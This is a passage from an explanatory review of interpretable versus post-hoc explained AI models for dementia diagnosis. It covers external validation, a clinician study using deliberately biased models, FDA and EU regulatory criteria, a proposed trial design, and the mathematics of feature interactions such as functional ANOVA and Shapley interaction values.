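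The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a pill contains the same compound in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs vary with the scanners, laboratories and patients. One good trial is therefore weaker evidence that a model will work in another hospital than it would be for a drug.

### What testing can reveal

Suppose a model detects 85% of people with Alzheimer's dementia and correctly clears 85% of people without it. In a research cohort of 1,000 people, half of whom have the disease, it produces 425 correct positive results and 75 false ones, so a positive result is right 85% of the time. In a general practice where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it produces 85 correct positive results and 135 false ones, so a positive result is right only 39% of the time.

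Two patients with identical measurements, one in each place, would get the same prediction and the same explanation, whether the explanation uses Shapley values computed against the same reference population or the terms of an additive model. The difference between the two places shows up only when someone tests the model on patients like those in the practice.

That test should include calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the people it gives an 80% probability of disease have the disease. The model in this example would be badly overconfident in general practice. If only the frequency of the disease had changed, the model's developers could correct this by subtracting about 2.2 from every patient's log-odds. That correction would not change any feature's contribution, so studying the contributions would not have revealed the error.

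External validation tests a model on people from outside the source of its training data. It can also reveal differences between models that look equally good, as it did with the transformer and CatBoost in the study by Xue and colleagues.

### Does the argument reach interpretable models?

Babic and colleagues explicitly exclude interpretable models from their main criticism. Their objection about false reasons does not apply to PANIC's curves, for example.

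But the more general argument does apply to interpretable models. PANIC gave many people the wrong diagnosis while showing the exact sum that led to it. Readers can also misuse a correct explanation. *To explain or not to explain* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Even if a curve clearly showed that low body weight raised a model's predicted risk of dementia, a doctor might advise a patient to gain weight, although weight loss can be an early effect of the disease.

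Babic and colleagues also oppose a general requirement for interpretable models, because medicine would have to give up deep learning and any benefits it brings. They make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as using predicted kidney damage to decide who gets a limited number of dialysis machines. For those decisions, they would accept a less accurate model in return for rules that everyone can see in advance. They also accept that complex models may have little advantage on structured data with meaningful features. Tables of brain volumes and protein levels fit that description fairly well, unlike raw scans or whole genomes. For models that use such tables, their position is therefore closer to Rudin's than it first appears.

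Supporters of interpretable models can accept everything the third camp wants, since they can validate an interpretable model like any other. They can also argue that reading a model reveals errors that a test set misses, such as PANIC's response to a mistyped age.

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can also reasonably reply that validation measures agreement with the labels, which may be wrong or circular. Explanations revealed the circular use of CDR scores in the NACC models of Guillén and Frias-Martinez, but external validation against the same kind of label would not have revealed it. A validation study would also have scored a model as correct for repeating the incomplete diagnosis of the 89-year-old man who probably had two diseases.

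Validation should still come first, because nothing else shows how often a model is right. Before any patient is involved, developers can use explanations to check what the validation measured. Babic and colleagues largely agree, as they accept that researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses and improve a system. The remaining disagreement is whether explanations help a doctor decide when to follow a prediction, which researchers can test.

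### A deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran one of the most informative tests, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. Each participant reviewed descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

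Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73%. For the next six, they received predictions from an AI model. 226 participants were randomly assigned to see heatmaps as well, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. For the last case, participants received advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained a network to recognise age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour expected participants to notice this and ignore the predictions.

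The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did far more harm than the standard models did good, and the heatmaps barely reduced that harm. Most of it came from participants diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour concluded that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance.

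Heatmaps may still have a small benefit. By a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent, a study would need about 7,600 judgments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.2 points. The heatmap group made only 4,068 judgments with AI, and some of those involved the standard models. Even if the 2.2-point difference is real, heatmaps removed only about a fifth of the harm.

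The network had learned to recognise age, and these heatmaps pointed to the evidence it used, so their faithfulness was probably not the main problem. The heatmaps should have made participants suspicious, but many followed the prediction anyway.

### How far this applies to dementia

The experiment was an online survey about acutely ill patients, and its participants were younger than average for their professions. Memory specialists usually have more time and can ask for another test before deciding. A list of features could also be easier to question than a heatmap. "Age over 80: +2.0" shows directly how the biased model used age, whereas participants who saw highlighted bones had to work out that the bones stood for age.

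Dementia is harder in another respect. Bones are obviously irrelevant to pneumonia, but the brain shrinks and its ventricles widen in normal ageing as well as in Alzheimer's disease. A network that had learned only to recognise age could therefore produce a heatmap that looked sensible to a neurologist. If clinicians missed the obvious warning, they would probably miss this one too.

A study of brain scans also found little benefit from heatmaps. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

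Other results look better for explanations but are harder to interpret. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the advice more often would have raised their accuracy, including an explanation that was merely persuasive. The chest X-ray experiment cited by defenders of post-hoc methods does not have this limitation, and its heatmaps helped radiologists overrule wrong predictions. This conflicts with Jabbour's finding, possibly because radiologists are better at reading heatmaps on X-rays than the hospital clinicians she tested, a limitation her team acknowledged.

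The type of explanation may matter too. The 2026 review describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three post-hoc methods: counterfactuals, which alter the image to show what would have changed the model's output; LRP heatmaps; or LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. People who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than the other two groups did. But the participants were not experts, and trust is valuable only when the model is reliable.

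In the dementia studies by Xu and colleagues and by Haghbin and colleagues, clinicians rated written reports, but neither study measured whether the reports improved diagnosis. Jabbour compared heatmaps with no heatmaps, and the experiment with 118 people compared post-hoc methods with each other, so neither can show whether a model interpretable by design would protect doctors better.

### What regulators ask for

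In the United States, explanations can affect whether the FDA regulates a program as a medical device at all. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
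2. It uses medical information of the kind that is relevant to a patient's care, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives health professionals recommendations to consider, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets them independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that fails the criteria can still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Any Alzheimer's model that takes a raw scan as input fails the first criterion, however well its designers explain it. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this program unless it also analyses PET scans.

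A model that uses only symptoms, demographic data and ordinary test results has a better chance of meeting the FDA's criteria. It could offer a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which the third criterion allows. A single risk score strictly fails that criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules where one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Genetic variants without established relevance to the diagnosis would be a problem, and some Alzheimer's models include dozens of variants.

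For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends describing in plain language the inputs, the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends showing information about the individual patient, including any missing values. One example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which its developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It still fails the criterion because doctors cannot see exactly which inputs it used, how independent the test data were, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

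The FDA therefore wants evidence of validation as well as an explanation, but does not prefer any one kind of explanation. Developers may use other approaches if a professional can still review the basis for the software's recommendations. At the town hall transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that even software based on a large language model may qualify.

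An interpretable model probably has an easier route, because its terms already identify the key variables. But a developer could also print a list of the features with the largest Shapley values, and the FDA's recommendations for this criterion do not include a check that such a list is faithful to the model or a standard test of whether doctors can use the information. Developers may need usability testing, but the agency does not specify what kind would be enough. Jabbour's results suggest this gap is serious, since her participants could see what was wrong with the biased model and still relied on it.

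A separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI software that counts as a device. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the draft treats transparency and explainability as important for showing that a device is safe and effective. Taylor (2026) reports that the agency has made finalising the guidance a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. It was still a draft as of October 2026.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty does not favour interpretable models over post-hoc explanations. It also does not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into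 force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to diagnostic software that counts as a medical device.

### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could adapt Jabbour's design to dementia. They would give memory specialists and family doctors the records of real patients and randomly assign each doctor to one of five groups:

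- no AI
- a prediction alone
- a prediction with the terms of an interpretable model
- a prediction with a post-hoc explanation of a black box
- a prediction with a scrambled explanation

The third and fourth groups need different models, because the two kinds of explanation are nearly the same for an additive model. The researchers would choose patients for whom the two models gave nearly equal probabilities, so that any difference between the groups would come from the explanations.

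Scrambled explanations would show whether an explanation's content matters or whether any explanation makes a prediction more persuasive. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a way to make them. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions, had experts check that the results didn't match a rare but plausible case, and did not tell the doctors that anything was wrong.

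The correct diagnoses should come from evidence other than the cognitive tests the doctors see. Amyloid and tau measurements could establish whether each patient had Alzheimer's disease, and long follow-up or an autopsy could help show what caused the symptoms. The patients should include some with two diseases, like the 89-year-old man.

The study must also include many wrong predictions, with different causes. Some could be ordinary errors, while others could come from a model that treats a skipped spinal tap as a sign of dementia. The main result would be the doctors' accuracy on these cases, reported separately from their accuracy when the model was right. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 62% to 67%, each group would need roughly 1,450 judgments of wrong predictions. This would take about 145 doctors per group judging ten such cases each, and more in practice, because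 one doctor's judgments tend to resemble each other.

If real explanations helped doctors only when the model was right, and scrambled ones helped just as much, the explanations would be helping only by persuading doctors to agree with the model. If doctors caught more errors with the interpretable model than with the post-hoc explanation, Rudin and those who agree with her would have the evidence they now lack. An explanation that passed would still need a trial in practice. Researchers would randomly assign memory clinics to use the model with or without the explanation, then count how many diagnoses later testing confirmed.

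## What an interaction between two biomarkers is

Ronge and colleagues reported that their factorization machine relied on interactions between APOE and temporal lobe volume. The same trained model can have a large interaction, a small one or none, depending on the scale of its output, on how someone separates interactions from main effects, and on which patients they average over. The reported interactions therefore don't necessarily mean, for example, that a shrunken temporal lobe is a stronger sign of dementia in people who carry e4.

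### Log-odds or probability

Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −2, and a small hippocampus and APOE e4 each add 1. The model has no interaction term.

| Patient has | Log-odds | Probability of dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.119 |
| Small hippocampus only | −1 | 0.269 |
| e4 only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

Each factor alone raises the probability by 0.150. If these increases added up, a patient with both factors would have a probability of 0.419. The model outputs 0.500, which is 0.081 higher, so the factors interact in the probabilities but not in the log-odds.

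The excess arises because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities gets steeper as it approaches 50%, so the second step of 1 raises the probability more than the first. In a clinic where even patients with neither factor had a 50% probability of dementia, the four probabilities would be 0.500, 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. The probability for a patient with both factors would then be 0.081 lower than the starting probability plus the two separate increases. In the table, each factor alone multiplies the probability by 2.26, so both together would multiply it by 5.09 if their effects multiplied, but the actual ratio is 4.19.

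Epidemiologists have argued for decades about what counts as an interaction. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The risk with both is 2.99 percentage points higher than it would be if the separate effects added, but only 0.78 times what it would be if their risk ratios multiplied. VanderWeele and Knol write that if two factors both affect an outcome, "there must be interaction on some scale". Reporting that an interaction exists therefore adds little to reporting that both factors matter.

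They advise choosing the scale to suit the decision. Removing asbestos would lower a smoker's risk by 3.55 points and a non-smoker's by 0.56, so a city with a limited budget should start with smokers' homes. The risk ratio for asbestos would suggest the opposite, because it is higher for non-smokers (6.1) than for smokers (4.7). Logue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias among Aging Veterans*, also call additive interactions easier to interpret. The choice of scale can determine whether a dementia study reports an interaction. *Assessment of Joint and Interactive Effects of Multimorbidity and Chronic Pain* found no multiplicative interaction between chronic pain and having several chronic diseases (p = 0.773), but found excess risk on the additive scale in the same people.

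Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps patients in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. No such change of scale can make the two effects go in the same direction. An interaction also remains when one factor has an effect only if a second factor is present, because a difference of zero stays zero on every scale. For other interactions, a claim that the interaction exists must specify the scale.

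PANIC and the factorization machine both compute scores by adding terms. SHAP can explain either the scores or the probabilities. It would find no interactions in PANIC's scores but would find them throughout its probabilities. With three diagnoses, even "log-odds" is ambiguous. PANIC is additive in the log-odds of dementia against normal cognition, but not in the log-odds of dementia against the other two diagnoses combined, because the latter requires adding the probabilities of those two diagnoses first.

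### One model, several sets of terms

Once the scale is fixed, whether two features interact has a definite answer. Two yes-or-no features interact if the effect of the first differs depending on whether the second is present. For continuous features, *SAILS* (2026) states the equivalent test with a mixed derivative, which measures how fast the effect of one feature changes as the other changes. The features interact if this derivative is nonzero anywhere. The test does not determine how much of a patient's score comes from the interaction and how much from main effects.

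Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show the difficulty with two of the simplest possible models. An AND model adds 1 to the score only if a patient has both a small hippocampus and wide ventricles. An OR model adds 1 if the patient has either or both. Clinically these are very different rules, since one requires two signs and the other accepts a single sign. But if all four combinations of the features are equally common, both models can be written in this form:

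| Term | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Each feature, if present | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Each feature, if absent | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Interaction, if both or neither are present | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Interaction, if exactly one is present | −0.25 | +0.25 |

For a patient with both signs, the terms in the AND column sum to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, and those in the OR column sum to 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1. The main effects are identical, and the interactions differ only in sign. A reader could not use a ranking by interaction size, such as the one Ronge and colleagues published, to tell which of the two rules a model had learned.

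Continuous features have a similar problem. Let *x*₁ be how far a patient's hippocampal volume lies below average and *x*₂ how far her tau lies above it, both in standard deviations. Suppose the model is

*score* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂

Another researcher might measure both features from a healthier starting point, one standard deviation better than average. The new values are *z*₁ = *x*₁ + 1 and *z*₂ = *x*₂ + 1, and the same model becomes

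*score* = *z*₁*z*₂ − 1

Every patient's score is unchanged, but the second version has no main effects. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, the product term accounts for a third of the variation in the score in the first version and all of it in the second. In general, moving the zero points of *x*₁ and *x*₂ to *α* and *β* turns a product term *dx*₁*x*₂ into *d*(*x*₁ − *α*)(*x*₂ − *β*) and adds *dβ* to the weight of *x*₁ and *dα* to the weight of *x*₂.

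This can mislead people who interpret real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model of California house prices whose raw term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. They also re-examined another group's simulation study of whether random forests could detect interactions between pairs of genetic variants. With the terms separated as in the AND and OR table, the study's "synergistic", "redundant" and "interaction only" scenarios all had interactions of the same size, 0.25. The synergistic scenario stood out because its main effects were three times as large.

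### The functional ANOVA conditions

To get a single answer, one needs a rule for dividing the score. The usual choice is the functional ANOVA, which writes a model as a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on:

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + …

On its own, this formula allows all the versions above. The functional ANOVA adds the condition that each term must contain nothing that a simpler term could express. For a model with two features, this means:

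- Each main effect averages zero over all patients.
- The interaction averages zero among patients who share any given value of the first feature.
- The interaction also averages zero among patients who share any given value of the second feature.

The AND table satisfies all three conditions. For example, among patients with a small hippocampus, the interaction is +0.25 for those with wide ventricles and −0.25 for the others, which averages to zero. The original AND rule has a single term worth 1 for patients with both signs. It does not satisfy the conditions because that term averages 0.5 among patients with a small hippocampus. This average depends only on the hippocampus, so it belongs in the main effect.

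*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) offers a more intuitive definition that is equivalent for two features. Pure interaction is what remains of the original model's output after subtracting the best possible additive model of it.

Hoeffding worked out the decomposition for independent features in 1948, and Stone and later Hooker extended it to dependent ones, according to *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that the decomposition is unique and stable for continuous features if every combination of values within the allowed ranges has some minimum probability density, which means that no combination can be impossible.

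Uniqueness is helpful, but the unique result may not be the one a doctor needs. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) makes this point about additive models generally, and questions whether a unique set of terms provides what "interpretability" means in a given use. In the earlier toy model, a small hippocampus added 2 to log-odds of −2, e4 added 1, and having both added another 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the functional ANOVA splits the log-odds for a patient with both into −0.25 + 1.25 + 0.75 + 0.25. The total is still 2, but the interaction shrinks from 1 to 0.25. The toy model's original terms compare the patient with someone who has neither feature, while the ANOVA terms compare her with the average patient. Either comparison can be useful if the reader knows which one it is.

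### Purification step by step

Lengerich and colleagues give an algorithm, called purification, that moves each piece of a model into the simplest term that can hold it. It works on models built from decision trees, such as EBMs, because an interaction in such a model is a table with one value for each combination of ranges. Let the rows of the table stand for hippocampal volume and the columns for ventricle width. The algorithm then does the following:

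1. Subtract each row's average from that row and add it to the main effect of hippocampal volume.
2. Subtract each column's average from that column and add it to the main effect of ventricle width.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Subtract the average of each main effect and add it to the starting value.

For the AND rule, the interaction table changes like this:

| Stage | Neither | Small hippocampus only | Wide ventricles only | Both |
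|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After step 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row and column now averages zero, so one round is enough. When features are correlated, the averages must give more weight to common combinations, and the algorithm needs more rounds because correcting the column averages moves the row averages away from zero again. For a model with three-way interactions, the algorithm starts with those and moves their averages into the pairs. The model's predictions stay the same throughout.

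EBMs need less purification than most tree models because they fit the main effects before the pairs, but they can still need some. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions. A doctor reading the original curve would have seen only part of that feature's main effect.

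### Raw products in a factorization machine

Training a factorization machine does not force its product terms to average zero, so they usually mix interaction and main effects.

The invented patient in the factorization machine example had a hippocampal volume 1.5 standard deviations below average and carried e4. With a weight of −0.38, the pair contributed 0.57 to her score. If 40% of the cohort carry e4 and carrying it is unrelated to hippocampal volume, purification leaves 0.34 of her 0.57 as interaction and moves 0.23 to the main effect of hippocampal volume. For a non-carrier with the same volume, the pair's raw contribution was zero, which purification splits into −0.23 in the interaction and +0.23 in the main effect.

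The Alzheimer's model has 109 features, so the main effect of the hippocampus can include a contribution from each of its 108 pairs with other features. Ronge and colleagues ranked the main features by the weights in the linear part alone, which omits these contributions. If the features are independent and each averages zero, the pairs contribute nothing to the main effects. With unscaled volumes in cubic centimetres, however, the problem would be severe. If most people's hippocampal volumes lie between 3 and 4, the product of volume and e4 is nearly the same for every carrier, so it mostly reflects the main effect of e4. Standardising would not fix the formula as printed, which squares the values, because the square of a standardised volume averages 1, not zero.

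Correlated volumes cause a different problem, because a curved effect of one volume can look like an interaction between two. If two standardised volumes are perfectly correlated, their product is the square of either one, which is a U-shaped curve of a single feature. For two normally distributed volumes with a correlation of 0.8, the sum of one U-shaped curve for each volume can reproduce 95% of the variation in their product. The linear part of a factorization machine cannot represent a curve, so the model could learn to use the product of two neighbouring volumes instead. Many of the interactions that Ronge and colleagues found involved regions in or near the hippocampus, and some of them may have been curved main effects. PANIC and EBMs fit a curve for each feature, so they could represent such effects directly.

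### Shapley interaction values

Post-hoc methods can list interactions too. An ordinary Shapley value averages the change in the output when one feature becomes known. A Shapley interaction value averages how much the effect of one feature changes when a second feature is also known. With *v*(*S*) again standing for the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known, the value for features *i* and *j* is

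*φ*ᵢⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*d* − 1)! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* that contains neither feature, and the first bracket is the weight of each set. To avoid double counting, each feature's main effect is its ordinary Shapley value minus half the sum of its interaction values.

With only two features, *S* must be the empty set, which has a weight of 1. As an example, we apply the AND model to a patient with both signs and assume that the two features are independent and each present in half of all patients.

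| Known about the patient | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| Small hippocampus | 0.50 |
| Wide ventricles | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The interaction value is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. A feature adds 0.25 if it becomes known first and 0.5 if it becomes known second, so its ordinary Shapley value is 0.375. Subtracting half the interaction leaves a main effect of 0.25. The full explanation is a baseline of 0.25, two main effects of 0.25 and an interaction of 0.25, the same as in the functional ANOVA.

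Ordinary Shapley values would give the same baseline and 0.375 for each feature, but would not show that the model requires both. An additive model could produce identical values for this patient. But if her ventricles turned out to be normal, the additive model's score would fall from 1 to 0.25, while the AND model's would fall to 0. Bordt and von Luxburg also point out that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions, if its shares of those interactions cancel out.

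### When Shapley explanations recover the model

Bordt and von Luxburg extended this idea to interactions among any number of features. An explanation of order 1 consists of ordinary Shapley values, one of order 2 adds pairs, and so on. Their theorem is that if a model is a sum of terms with at most *n* features each, a Shapley explanation of order *n* recovers it as such a sum. The theorem holds in either of two cases:

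- The explanation uses interventional SHAP, which draws the unknown features from the whole population. The features may be correlated in any way.
- The explanation uses observational SHAP, which averages over people who match the patient on the known features, and the features are independent.

The proof depends on a cancellation. Take a model with pairs but no larger interactions. The three-way interaction among features 1, 2 and 3 is a sum of average outputs with alternating signs, which one can group as follows:

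[*v*(1,2,3) − *v*(1,2)] − [*v*(1,3) − *v*(1)] − [*v*(2,3) − *v*(2)] + [*v*(3) − *v*(nothing)]

Each bracket measures the effect of knowing feature 3. The part of the model that uses only features 1 and 2 does not change when feature 3 is set to a chosen value, and if the features are independent, knowing feature 3 gives no information about the other two. All four brackets are then zero for that part. Every part of the model lacks at least one of the three features, so the same argument applies to each, and the three-way interaction is zero. Shapley values of order 2 differ from the model's true terms only by shares of larger interactions, and since there are none here, the two match.

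A post-hoc method can therefore recover every interaction in the factorization machine on its own or in an EBM with pairs, though the recovered terms may differ from those in the designer's formula. If the features are independent, the method recovers the purified terms, so it would return the invented patient's 0.57 as 0.34 and 0.23. For these models, a reader learns nearly the same thing about interactions from a built-in explanation as from a post-hoc one.

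In *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary ensemble of decision trees but limit each tree to two levels of questions, so no path through a tree can use more than two features. After training, they collect all the paths that use the same feature or pair of features and purify the result. This conversion happens after training, as in a post-hoc method, but the explanation is built in because the resulting main effects and pairwise interactions are exactly equivalent to the trained model.

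A difference remains for models without such a limit, such as deep networks, where interactions may involve any number of features. In a Shapley explanation of order 2, each pair's value includes half of every three-way interaction the pair belongs to, a third of every four-way interaction, and so on. A reader sees a number for APOE and the temporal lobe but cannot tell how much of it depends on a third feature. This applies to the combined model of Ronge and colleagues, because its deep network can learn interactions of any size.

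Estimation is also harder. Bordt and von Luxburg computed their explanations using every set of features, which was possible because most of their data sets had about ten features. When they explained a classifier that predicts whether people have long commutes, interactions among four and five features appeared if they used 500 people to estimate each average output, but disappeared if they used 5,000. The largest Alzheimer's cohorts have that many people, but ADNI does not.

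### Correlated biomarkers

So far, the AND example has assumed that a small hippocampus and wide ventricles are unrelated. They were related in an earlier example, where 40 out of 100 people had both signs, 40 had neither, 10 had only a small hippocampus, and 10 had only wide ventricles. The AND model's average output for this group is 0.40, and its output for a patient with both signs is 1. For that patient, the methods no longer give the same result.

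| Method | Each main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.40 | −0.20 |

All three rows describe the same model, add up to 1 when the baseline of 0.40 is included, and reduce to the same ordinary Shapley value of 0.30 per feature. Interventional SHAP combines a small hippocampus with ventricles drawn from all 100 people, half of whom have wide ones, so the average output is 0.5. Observational SHAP uses only the 50 people with a small hippocampus, of whom 40 have wide ventricles, so the average output is 0.8. The functional ANOVA fits the best additive model to all 100 people. This additive model gives 0.9 to a patient with both signs, which leaves 0.10 for the interaction.

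*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the functional ANOVA of correlated categories. For two yes-or-no features, the interaction for each combination is a constant divided by the share of people with that combination, with a plus sign if the features match and a minus sign if they differ. Here the constant is 0.04, so the interaction is 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.10 for the common combinations and −0.04 / 0.1 = −0.40 for the rare ones. The interaction is therefore largest in magnitude for the patients on whom a cohort has the least data. If every patient had both signs or neither, AND and OR would give each patient the same score, and no amount of data could distinguish the two rules.

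The term "functional ANOVA" can refer to more than one formula. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses it for the formula based on conditional averages, which gives −0.20 in this example. The two definitions give the same result when the features are independent, but here their results have opposite signs.

Observational SHAP seems the worst choice for claims about interactions, because it can report interactions that the model doesn't contain. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with a model that adds two correlated features, *x*₁ + *x*₂. If the correlation is 0.8 and both values are 1, observational SHAP reports main effects of 1.8 each and an interaction of −1.6. Interventional SHAP and the functional ANOVA both report main effects of 1 each and no interaction. When an interaction exists, interventional SHAP is suited to finding out what the model would do if someone changed an input, while the functional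 ANOVA is suited to measuring how much of the model's behaviour on real patients a set of separate curves would miss.

Either way, the size of the interaction depends on the patients. If a hospital used a model trained on ADNI without changing it, the interaction between two biomarkers could grow or shrink because the biomarkers were less correlated among the hospital's patients. In the intensive care model, Lengerich and colleagues got different curves for blood urea nitrogen when they assumed different distributions of patients. They recommend using the true distribution, but nobody knows it exactly, and estimating it for dozens of biomarkers at once is hard.

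### Interactions in the disease

Even a precise statement about an interaction in a model describes only the model. VanderWeele and Knol distinguish statistical, mechanistic and biological interactions. In a mechanistic interaction, some people would develop a disease if exposed to both factors but not if exposed to only one. In a biological interaction, the two factors physically act on each other.

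Under strong assumptions, a mechanistic interaction can be inferred from risks. Suppose the two factors in the first table were e4 and high blood pressure, that both caused dementia, and that nothing else confounded the comparison. If neither factor ever protected anyone, the excess of 0.081 would mean that at least 8.1% of people would develop dementia with both factors but not with either one alone. Without the assumption about protection, the risk with both factors would have to exceed the sum of the two separate risks. These risks fail that stricter test, because 0.500 is less than 0.269 + 0.269.

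A mechanistic interaction still does not require any contact between the factors. In one of their examples, two gene variants each stop the body from making a different protein, and disease follows only if both proteins are missing. The variants interact perfectly in the data, but the proteins are absent and so cannot interact physically. In another example, a disease requires two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One factor raises the first probability to 2%, and the other raises the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither factor, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. The data pass even the strictest test for a mechanistic interaction, although neither factor changes what the other does.

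This kind of reasoning applies even less to many biomarkers, because they are not causes. A small hippocampus is largely a result of Alzheimer's disease, so its interaction with e4 in a diagnostic model means that its strength as evidence of the disease depends on whether a person carries e4. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of disease contain no interaction if the ratio of the odds of a small hippocampus in patients to the odds in controls is the same for e4 carriers and non-carriers. Anything that changes this odds ratio in only one of the two groups creates an interaction. For example, if the non-carriers among the controls happened to be older than the carriers, more of them would have small hippocampi from ageing alone. A small hippocampus would then be weaker evidence of Alzheimer's in non-carriers, and a model without age as an input would learn an interaction between the hippocampus and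 e4, even if e4 had no effect on the hippocampus.

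## Interactions reported in Alzheimer's data

The leading interactions in the model of Ronge and colleagues were between APOE and the volumes of the temporal and frontal lobes. If that result reflects the disease rather than one architecture or group of volunteers, it should also appear with other models and in other patients. Several groups have published interactions since 2019, some using models that are interpretable by design and others explaining a black-box model after training.

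### Rules about blood proteins

Das, Ito and colleagues (2019), in *An interpretable machine learning model for diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*, used 14 blood proteins to distinguish 97 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's from 54 healthy ones. Their model, SHIMR, is a weighted sum of short rules:

*score* = *b* + *a*₁*h*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*h*₂(*x*) + …

Each *h* is 1 if the patient meets every condition in a rule, such as "protein A is between 1 and 2, and protein B is above 0.5", and 0 otherwise. Training adds rules one at a time and penalises the total size of the weights, so nearly all possible rules get zero weight. The AUC was 0.86 in cross-validation, compared with 0.73 for a single decision tree.

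A rule with two conditions works like the AND model. If the conditions are unrelated and each is true of half the patients, only a third of the variation in the rule's output is interaction after purification. Rules can also cancel each other's interactions. If "A high and B high" and "A high and B low" each add 0.4, the two rules together add 0.4 whenever A is high, whatever the value of B.

Das and colleagues drew the rules as a grid that shows which proteins and ranges make up each rule. They did not single out any combinations or test whether any would reappear in other people. With only three ranges per protein, 14 proteins would allow about 268 million different rules, but the study had 151 participants. The penalty keeps the model short, but data from another 151 people could easily produce a different short model.

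### Age and APOE in people with MCI

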